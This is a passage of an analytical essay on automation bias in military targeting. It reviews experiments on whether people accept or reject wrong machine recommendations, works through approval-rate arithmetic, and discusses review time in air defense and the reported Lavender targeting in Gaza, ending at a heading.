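No single level of reliability separates useful cues from harmful ones. A system that misses many targets can still help if its marks are usually right. Monfort and colleagues cite an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) in which people performed better with software that missed as many as 70% of targets than with no software at all. Each target the software marked was one fewer for the person to find.

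Automated cues, whether right or wrong, affect people most when targets are hard to see. Reiner and colleagues found that automatic detection helped soldiers most at night, when figures were hard to see. In the tank experiment, false icons did the most damage when targets were far away. Dzindolet and colleagues had likewise found in 2001 that an aid's unreliability affected people only on difficult tasks. When people can hardly see an object, a correct mark lets them find something they could not have found alone, but they are also less able to recognize a wrong mark. Software that marks distant or obscured objects therefore has to be more reliable than software that marks obvious ones, although distant and obscured objects are presumably also the hardest for software to detect.

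Cues also help more when the person has separate evidence. Combining the person's 1.5 with the software's 2.0 can yield 2.5 only if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible result falls to about 2.1, barely above the software's 2.0 alone. An approver who looks at the same blurred image that the software analyzed is likely in roughly that position, because a decoy or an odd shadow may cause the same error in both. The officer with the warehouse on the screen may learn more by calling someone who knows the building than by looking longer at the marked picture.

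## Why do people accept wrong machine recommendations?

Separate evidence helps only if the person uses it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

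Following a machine's wrong advice is a commission error. The officer with the warehouse on the screen would make one by approving the recommended attack despite a report in the same file that the building stores grain. Missing something because the machine gave no alert is an omission error. The officer would make one by overlooking a clinic next door because the software, which normally flags protected buildings, did not flag it.

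*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates automation bias from simple ignorance by requiring that the person could have found contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction that contradicts the visible instrument readings shows automation bias, while a pilot with no contrary readings does not. The paper also excludes errors caused by being given an unreasonable workload. By this standard, the Patriot crew whose screen showed only a ballistic missile in 2003 was mostly ignorant, and an approver with a few seconds for each target is mostly rushed. Better information would help the crew and more time would help the approver, but a biased person already has both and does not use them.

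### An experiment with a comparison group

To show that the machine causes such errors, an experimenter has to know how people perform without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events in about 67 minutes.

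Half the students had a computer aid that announced each event and gave them instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, among the six that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
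| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 65% | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

The students without the aid had the same gauges and the same joystick task, so general inattention cannot explain the gap between 41% and 3%. Only one student with the aid rejected all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

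The aid improved performance over the whole session. The published abstract's claim that people without the aid outperformed those with it applies only to the events on which the aid failed. The 3% figure makes performance look slightly better than it was, because the researchers counted a miss only if a student did not respond at all, whereas for the other events a correct response required pressing the right button. They scored both groups the same way, so the comparison is still fair.

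Checking was unusually easy in this experiment because the gauges were on the same screen as the aid and were never wrong. Approvers rarely have an infallible source to check against. But they know that a mistake may kill someone, while the students were there for course credit.

### Shortcut, excessive trust or sensible economy?

Skitka and colleagues explain automation bias as a mental shortcut. People avoid mental effort where they can, and a recommendation saves them the work of gathering and weighing evidence. If this is right, people accept wrong recommendations mainly because they do not look for contrary evidence. Showing them that evidence should largely eliminate the errors, and their opinion of the machine should matter little.

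Another explanation is that people trust the machine more than they should. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this view to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. If the view is right, errors will rise and fall with trust, and some people will follow the machine even after seeing evidence against its recommendation.

It is also possible that people are using limited attention sensibly. Checking takes effort and draws attention away from other work, so it is worthwhile only if

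probability of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time and a check reveals 70% of its errors. Checking is then worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about 29 times the burden of a check. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, the harm has to be about 143 times the burden. People should therefore check less as software improves, and more when the stakes rise or checking becomes easier. On this account, people can follow a good policy and still occasionally accept a wrong recommendation. Alberdi et al. (2009) make the related argument that omission errors often come from making decisions under uncertainty and not from complacency.

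The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the trust account, in which people accept wrong recommendations because they overestimate the machine's accuracy.

Trust may still explain differences between students. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but this may be because students who check more also discover more errors. The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between following wrong instructions and feeling that the aid had taken over some of the responsibility. In Aviation Today, Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

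### Failing to look and failing to see

Skitka tested the shortcut account with a written scenario that told students what the gauges showed, so they did not have to look. The 70 students read that a computer advised shutting down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable both sources were. Choices were scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so there was no overall bias toward either source. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it.

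This suggests that people make commission errors because they do not check. But the students had no other task and did not have to notice anything themselves, so the scenario shows only that people can weigh the evidence once they have it clearly in mind.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) recorded what engineering students looked at while they supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, software named the fault for 42 of them, and they could open the relevant readings before ordering a repair. Late in the session, the software gave its first wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 accepted it, although 13 of the 14 students who worked without the software diagnosed the same fault correctly.

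Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. The students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings did not fit, while those who missed it had spent no longer on each reading than usual.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted a wrong diagnosis:

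- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low.
- One could report the contradiction and had followed the software anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

The four students in the middle group consulted the contrary evidence but did not take it in, an error that Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and defer to the machine. The students' error does not fit easily into either category.

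The shortcut account explains the six incomplete checks well, and can explain the four inattentive ones if taking in a reading counts as effort. Only one student behaved as the trust account predicts for someone who knows that the evidence conflicts. The idea of sensible economy explains the four inattentive checks least well, because those students did the work of checking and gained nothing from it. It does fit how students checked when the software was right. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening most of the necessary ones. They also completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest.

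A log of which files an officer opened before approving an attack is therefore weak evidence that the officer exercised judgment. The officer could have opened the report about the grain and closed it a few seconds later without taking in what it said.

### Choosing targets and redirecting missiles

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) tested decision-support software in a "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which 18 participants paired enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One version of the software only organized the information. Three others also helped with the decision, and the most automated recommended a single best pairing. The software was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

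Correct advice made people faster. When the advice was wrong, they chose less accurately than people with no software, and Manzey and colleagues report that accuracy fell most with the single recommendation. At 80% reliability, wrong advice hurt performance more when the software helped with the decision than when it only organized information. At 60%, it hurt performance with both kinds of software. An experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) found a similar effect in pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Wrong information made the pilots perform worse than they did unaided, especially when the system also recommended a response.

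The life-support experiment did not reproduce this difference. Among students whose software only diagnosed, 43% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% when it also recommended actions and 36% when it carried them out after approval. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, software that only describes a situation can evidently mislead people too.

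People given a list of options may still not make a real choice. Cummings and colleagues cite the 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia. The captain entered the first letter of a navigation point and accepted the computer's first suggestion, which was 132 miles off. The plane turned off course, and the crew realized that something was wrong and turned back, but the plane hit a mountain. An approver who takes the top entry on a ranked target list without comparing it with the others runs a similar risk.

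In a study of redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, Cummings and Guerlain (2004) had people supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles while new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both intervals. The chapter by Cummings and colleagues reports a similar limit of about 16 aircraft in air traffic control. These results describe the effect of workload and don't measure how often people follow wrong advice. They matter here because an operator at that limit has no attention to spare for checking a recommendation, however skeptical they may be.

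The display can also make a recommendation hard to check. Cummings and Bruni (2005) showed military personnel two displays for matching missiles to missions. The detailed one gave them too much work. The other used graphics and a search algorithm to narrow the options, but users felt it left out too much to understand the problem fully. An approver needs enough detail to see why a recommendation might be wrong, and that detail takes time to read.

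### Why better software makes its remaining errors harder to catch

People who have repeatedly seen correct recommendations have less reason to check the next one carefully. As software improves, errors become rarer, and the watchkeeping experiments showed that people demand more evidence before they report a rare signal. The remaining errors may also be more convincing, because developers can most easily find and fix the obvious ones.

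The second life-support experiment suggests that people are less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they have already seen the software fail. The software gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all 88 one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had received the earlier wrong diagnosis accepted the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the software gave five or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference. Only 11 students made this error, which is too few to be conclusive.

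In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure regained much of their trust as the software kept working, but they kept checking more thoroughly than the other students. Trust ratings therefore do not always reflect how thoroughly people check. People who use a highly reliable system have few chances to learn from failures in this way. If software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an approver handles 20 a day, the approver will encounter an error about once every 50 working days, and may not find out that the recommendation was wrong.

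More accurate software can let fewer errors through even when the approver catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a program is wrong in 200 of 1,000 recommendations and the approver catches 80% of the errors, so that 40 get through. An improved program is wrong in only 50. If the approver now catches 30% of those, 35 get through. More than 40 would get through only if the approver caught less than a fifth. But the approver now catches 15 errors instead of 160, which makes an argument for the system that relies on human review much weaker.

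### How large is the bias with current AI?

Jovchevski and colleagues regard automation bias as a robust and recurrent risk in many fields, but its size varies widely. In two earlier experiments with the life-support task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. In the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 43% and 12.5% did. Tasks, training and earlier software failures all affect the rate, so none of these percentages can be applied to approvers in general.

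Evidence on newer AI comes largely from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists reading mammograms wrong suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, and the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the suggestions. But in a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

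Researchers have found complacency when people had several tasks competing for their attention. But Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed medical studies in which people followed wrong advice even when they had only one task. Giving an approver nothing else to do may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

People can also reject correct recommendations. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it even though it outperforms them. Seeing a failure made the life-support students check more carefully, but it might lead an approver to dismiss good advice. Experiments since 2024 have begun to examine both tendencies in decisions about lethal force.

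### What an agreement rate conceals

A lenient approver and a nominal one can approve the same share of proposals, as in the earlier example with 100 proposals, even when errors are rarer. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an approver rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The approver catches 15 errors, lets 35 through and rejects about 48 correct recommendations. The approval rate is about 94%.

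Two other approvers with that rate would catch far fewer errors or far more:

| Approver | Approval rate | Errors caught | Errors approved | Sound recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random | 94% | 3 | 47 | 59 |
| The approver above | 94% | 15 | 35 | 48 |
| Highly selective | 94% | 45 | 5 | 18 |

With about 62 refusals to distribute, an approver could even catch all 50 errors or none.

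The approver in the middle row exercises some judgment, with a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1, but approving everything would produce more correct decisions (950 instead of about 918). The approver prevents 15 wrong attacks but also refuses 48 sound ones, so the review is worthwhile only if attacking a wrong target is more than about three times as bad as refusing a sound one.

The approval rate is also a poor measure of changes over time. If the developers improve the software so that only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the approver rejects the same shares of correct and wrong recommendations as before, the approval rate rises only from 94% to 95%, while the number of wrong attacks the approver authorizes falls from 35 to 7.

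## Do soldiers trust targeting software too much or too little?

To find out whether soldiers trust targeting software too much or too little, researchers have to count both the wrong proposals soldiers approve and the sound ones they refuse. The same person can make both errors, for instance by refusing proposals at random. Few experiments on lethal force count both properly, which is one reason their results seem to conflict. Civilians usually deferred to a robot, American cadets rarely deferred to an algorithm, Israeli personnel preferred human sources, and Australian cadets seemed to ignore the software altogether.

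### Civilians with a machine adviser

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured airplanes belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They then saw an identification that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The main measure was how often they changed it.

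People with the least exposure to AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little exposure relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The result for people with the most exposure is less certain than a sample of 9,000 would suggest, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Their exposure consisted mostly of hearing about AI, using it or doing some programming, and few of them had shown that they understood it.

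Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a harder task and made the stakes more vivid. In their first experiment, 135 civilians were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight gray images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a friendly one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

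The robot disagreed with half the answers, chosen at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about firing 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right. Results were similar whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. They trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

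Participants still relied partly on their own memory. If they had reversed answers regardless of what they remembered, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. The published figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. They were also more likely to keep their first answer when they had felt sure of it.

It also wasn't foolish of participants to defer to the robot, given what they knew. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is equally accurate. When the two disagree, the participant should think each is equally likely to be right, and so should not expect switching to make them less accurate. Their mistake was to overestimate the robot, which they rated as highly intelligent although it had described itself as fallible. They got no feedback to correct this estimate, and they could not check the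 symbols once these had disappeared. Under the definition of automation bias that requires contrary evidence to be available, most of their errors came from ignorance rather than automation bias. But approvers in war often get no feedback either, so the experiment is a fair warning about people who are unsure and cannot check.

### West Point cadets

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that people who identify aircraft for the military would do it the same way as the public. In May 2025, the researchers gave the airplane task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

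Each participant judged ten airplanes. The first five pictures showed enough detail for a careful person to identify the airplane within the time limit of seven or ten seconds. The researchers measured automation bias only on these easier pictures, and only when the advice came from an algorithm.

| Easier pictures with an algorithm's advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, with right and wrong advice together | 516 | 1,592 |
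| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated share who switched when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these trials, including those in which the algorithm was right and nobody could make this error. The algorithm was wrong about half the time, so people followed its advice in about twice those percentages of the trials where it was wrong. The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex and several other differences. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

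Doubling the 44.4% and 45.1% in the same way would mean that both groups rejected about nine-tenths of the right advice, which is hard to believe. "Rejecting" here means not switching, so the counts appear to include participants whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch when the algorithm agreed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the counts can't support that if they include cases of agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

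They also cite USS Vincennes as a real case of algorithm aversion, but that example depends on the mistaken claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner.

The figures for wrong advice probably understate how well the cadets resisted it. Only someone whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets were right more often than the civilians. In an untimed practice round, the cadets identified 77% of the airplanes correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. If those scores carried over to the main task, cadets gave up about 11% of their correct answers when wrong advice contradicted them, and civilians about 35%.

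The practice scores also suggest a simple explanation for the gap: the cadets could do the task. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. Cadets still do better after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the adjustment is probably incomplete because five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes AI, may be responsible, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports the effect of training as a finding of the study. But the researchers did not assign some cadets to training and others to none, or test cadets before and after training. Once the statistical model controlled for group, participants with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This result does not support the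 idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, though the model tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported.

Other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an airplane doesn't depend on knowing about technology, although they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those years. The civilians lived in nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. The cadets were also volunteers, and 45% of those invited took part.

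The cadets did not distrust AI in general, and their average trust score was slightly higher than the civilians' (0.61 against 0.59). But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians leaned the other way. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether human or algorithm, as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The comparable civilians hardly responded to the description. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but it could not have improved their accuracy in this experiment because the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others.

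Everyone in both surveys gave an answer before seeing the advice, as in the judge-first procedure. An approver normally sees the recommendation first. The cadets might therefore follow wrong advice more than 8.3% of the time if they were working through a list of proposed targets.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026), in *Black Box Warfare*, report stronger evidence of aversion to the software. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a proposed strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*,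 adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results concern which source people prefer. The project's web page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, lists as a key question whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI or rely more on human assessments. The page does not mention planting wrong recommendations for participants to catch, and neither does Shereshevsky's summary or the paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*).

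A preference for human sources does not show how well people distinguish sound strikes from wrong ones. If participants refuse ten more strikes in every 100 when software rather than a person proposes them, those ten could all be wrong or all be sound. The participants are applying a stricter criterion to the software, but the refusal rate alone is not enough to determine their sensitivity.

The preference for the human source may not be a bias, because an officer may have reasons to think the software is worse at identifying who else is in a building. That officer might accept either source for a strike on an empty field but only the human one for a strike near a school. High stakes alone call for more caution with both sources, so an officer who rejects only the software near a school must also believe that it errs more often, or feel that killing on a computer's recommendation is worse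 in itself.

Some military advisees do express that second feeling. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another considered the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. An approver with that attitude might refuse to let software decide whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths, yet accept without question its claim that a building is an ammunition store. No one with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but this is weak reassurance because people who do so may not notice.

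### What explanations changed

When the Israeli participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and software sources disappeared. In its abstract, *Black Box Warfare* credits "explainable AI" features with reducing aversion and promoting "more thoughtful evaluations" of recommendations. A reader commenting on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, says the second experiment gave three points of source data for each strike. If only the second experiment included this detail, the comparison is between groups tested separately, and other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the result.

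Explanations could close the gap by improving judgment or simply by making people more comfortable with software. Suppose the officer reviewing the warehouse can now see the sources behind the recommendation. The officer might notice that all the reports of trucks at night come from one old drone video, and refuse. Or the officer might approve the strike without reading the sources, because the list makes the recommendation look well researched. The officer would approve fewer wrong strikes in the first case and more in the second, but the average approval rates for human and software sources could converge in both. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to attach explanations to some wrong recommendations.

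Kahn and colleagues write that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, they add that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently.

### Australian cadets and labeled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared with either a gun or a harmless object such as a camera. The cadets could click to shoot or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile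 intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets decided correctly. What the stranger was holding did have an effect in three of the four sets of clips.

The researchers had warned the cadets before the experiment that the labels might be inaccurate. Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some cadets to ignore them, and also suggest that people trust what they can see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar system. Ignoring the labels was a good policy because half of the labels were wrong, so following every one would have misled a cadet about as often as it helped.

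Labels could have affected the cadets' decisions even though the effect was not significant. In the sharper footage from the first series, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that such a label could have moved a cadet's chance of deciding correctly from 50% to anywhere between about 40% and 60%. Effects could also have canceled out if the presence of labels made cadets more willing to shoot. They would then have made more correct decisions about armed strangers and fewer about unarmed ones, with little change overall.

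In the second series, cadets made few mistakes even without labels, so accurate labels could not help much. Cadets made more mistakes in the first series, although Dobos and colleagues describe the right choice in their scenarios as obvious. If their model is an ordinary logistic one, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Accurate labels should have helped most in the camera cases, but the researchers estimated only one average effect of labels for each set of clips, so their figures don't show whether labels prevented any of these shots.

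### Resistance in experiments, deference in operations

The experiments differ in what participants could check and in what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | How often the machine was right | What participants could check | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | About half the time | Their own memory | Reversals and accuracy |
| Kahn and colleagues | About half the time | The picture, on easier trials | Switching after right and wrong advice |
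| Dobos and colleagues | About half the time | The video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No rate reported | Details about the intelligence, for some strikes | Willingness to approve, by source |

In each experiment that scored people's decisions as right or wrong, the machine's advice was no more accurate than chance. No army would knowingly field such a system, and participants lost no accuracy by ignoring it. These experiments can therefore show that people follow bad advice, but they are poorly suited to showing that people trust good software too little.

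These experiments also test only a person's first encounter with a system. Participants made 10 or 12 decisions, and Holbrook and colleagues never told theirs which answers had been right. An approver in a headquarters may see hundreds of sound recommendations before meeting a wrong one. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the software fail seemed more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. So a soldier could be wary of a new system in the first week and hardly check it after six months. If so, the Israeli result and the reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza could both be accurate.

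An army can also override its soldiers' caution. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would not call this automation bias, because senior officers would have decided how much to trust the algorithm. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked in a culture that encouraged this kind of trust. An officer who would prefer a human analyst's opinion may have no analyst to ask, or may have orders to approve a certain number of targets.

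Approvers who reject more targets may still authorize many more attacks if software proposes enough of them. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that could produce 50 a day. If approvers accept 90% of the human-identified targets but only 60% of the software's, approvals rise from 90 to almost 11,000 a year. Shereshevsky is concerned with the scale of lawful destruction, but the same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If one in 50 approved targets were wrong, wrong attacks would rise from about two a year to about 220.

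In the 2025 sonar experiment, trained personnel rejected about three-quarters of the software's wrong marks. That experiment had already provided some direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population before Kahn and colleagues reported what they describe as the first. The sonar personnel were doing their own job and saw the marks before deciding, so their results are probably a better guide to how working approvers behave than those of either group of cadets.

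Soldiers therefore do not automatically obey targeting software, at least when it is new to them, when they have been warned about it, or when they can see the target for themselves. None of these experiments shows that soldiers would still resist after months of work with a system that is nearly always right.

### A decisive test

To settle the question, researchers would need to test people who actually approve engagements, using an interface they know. Software would propose targets with realistic accuracy, and the researchers would plant a few wrong proposals with enough contrary evidence in the file for a careful person to catch them. They would randomly attribute the same proposals to software or to a human analyst, and have a comparison group judge the raw evidence without a recommendation. Some approvers would record their own assessment before seeing the recommendation, and others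 would see it immediately. The researchers would count how many wrong proposals people approved and how many sound ones they refused, then test the same people again after several months of use.

Researchers would also need to randomly assign explanations to both right and wrong proposals. If explanations help approvers judge, they should approve fewer wrong proposals and at least as many right ones. If they approved more of both, that would mean the explanations had mainly made them more lenient.

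Such a test needs many approvers because errors are rare. If 2% of proposals are wrong, an approver who reviews 100 of them sees only two errors. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a group that catches half the errors from one that catches 70% takes about 93 errors per group. Each group would have to review about 4,650 proposals, which requires 47 approvers, and somewhat more if some approvers are consistently better than others. Researchers could save time by making a fifth of the proposals wrong, but approvers would soon notice and start checking more carefully than they do at work.

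## How much time do approvers get, and how much do they need?

An approver who doubts a proposal still needs time to check it. Researchers set the time limit in experiments, but in war it comes from an incoming missile or a commander's schedule.

### Accuracy under time pressure

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested time pressure in two luggage-screening experiments published in 2022. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced accuracy with or without an aid. When the advice came afterward, the shorter limit hurt only the people without one. Time pressure never improved overall performance, though hurried people could have come closer to a good aid's accuracy by relying on it more. Person and aid together mostly did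 worse than the aid alone.

Too many cases can do the same damage as too little time for each, as the experiment on redirecting Tomahawk missiles showed.

A simple model shows how accuracy might fall as viewing time gets shorter. If a person gathers evidence from a noisy picture at a steady rate, their ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones (sensitivity, or d') grows with the square root of viewing time. An approver with a d' of 2 after a minute would have about 1.2 after 20 seconds and 0.6 after 5 seconds. With no bias toward approving or rejecting, that approver would catch 84% of wrong proposals after a minute, 72% after 20 seconds and 61% after 5 seconds.

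Intelligence files work differently. If the fact that shows the warehouse is not a valid target is on the fourth page, an officer who stops before that page will almost certainly miss it. If the fact is not in the file, another hour of reading won't help. Understanding an error in the field therefore requires knowing both how long the approver had and whether contrary evidence was available.

### Missiles and buildings

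A cruise missile flying at 300 meters a second that first appears on a ship's radar 30 kilometers away will arrive in 100 seconds. If a radar plane spots it at 120 kilometers, it will arrive in 400 seconds, but no commander can add to that time once the missile is in view. Patriot allows only 15 seconds for a veto. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that automated air defenses work within a narrow range of conditions, using parameters that people set in advance. People therefore have to exercise much of their judgment before the attack, when they decide which tracks the system may fire at and whether to turn on its automatic mode.

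Planned strikes on fixed targets such as buildings can wait, so the commander decides how many targets to hit and when, which determines how long people have to review each one. A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), said that in the usual American process staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Summers adds that in British doctrine a legal adviser judges whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser judges whether it should. No fixed rule settles the second question, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it in seconds.

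Delaying a strike is risky even when the target is a building, because an enemy that survives the first day can hit back. Mobile targets fall in between. If the enemy will move a missile launcher in ten minutes, the commander has to decide before then, but can still choose not to strike.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about review time concerns Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to the Israeli magazine +972. The magazine's April 2024 report relied on six anonymous intelligence officers. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey) cites the report's two famous figures, that Lavender listed 37,000 people and that some soldiers validated a target in 20 seconds. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites two more of the magazine's claims, that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" and that the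 system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement that The Guardian published the same month. The military said it had no AI system for identifying militants, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. This is the military's own account, not the finding of an inquiry.

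The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender was, but less clearly about the reviews. A directive can require an independent examination, and an analyst with a long list can still complete it in 20 seconds. A strike also took more than those 20 seconds, since in +972's account, locating the person and estimating how many civilians would die were separate steps. In the replica experiment, Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human officers. This is some reason to doubt that everyone deferred to the software, but the experiment did not cover the actual reviews in Gaza.

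According to the magazine's sources, the officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the marked person was a man. That check would catch a woman who had her husband's phone, but it could not catch a man whom the software had wrongly identified as a militant. If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. An officer could have found such a mistake only by reviewing the intelligence behind the mark.

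### Maven and the first day in Iran

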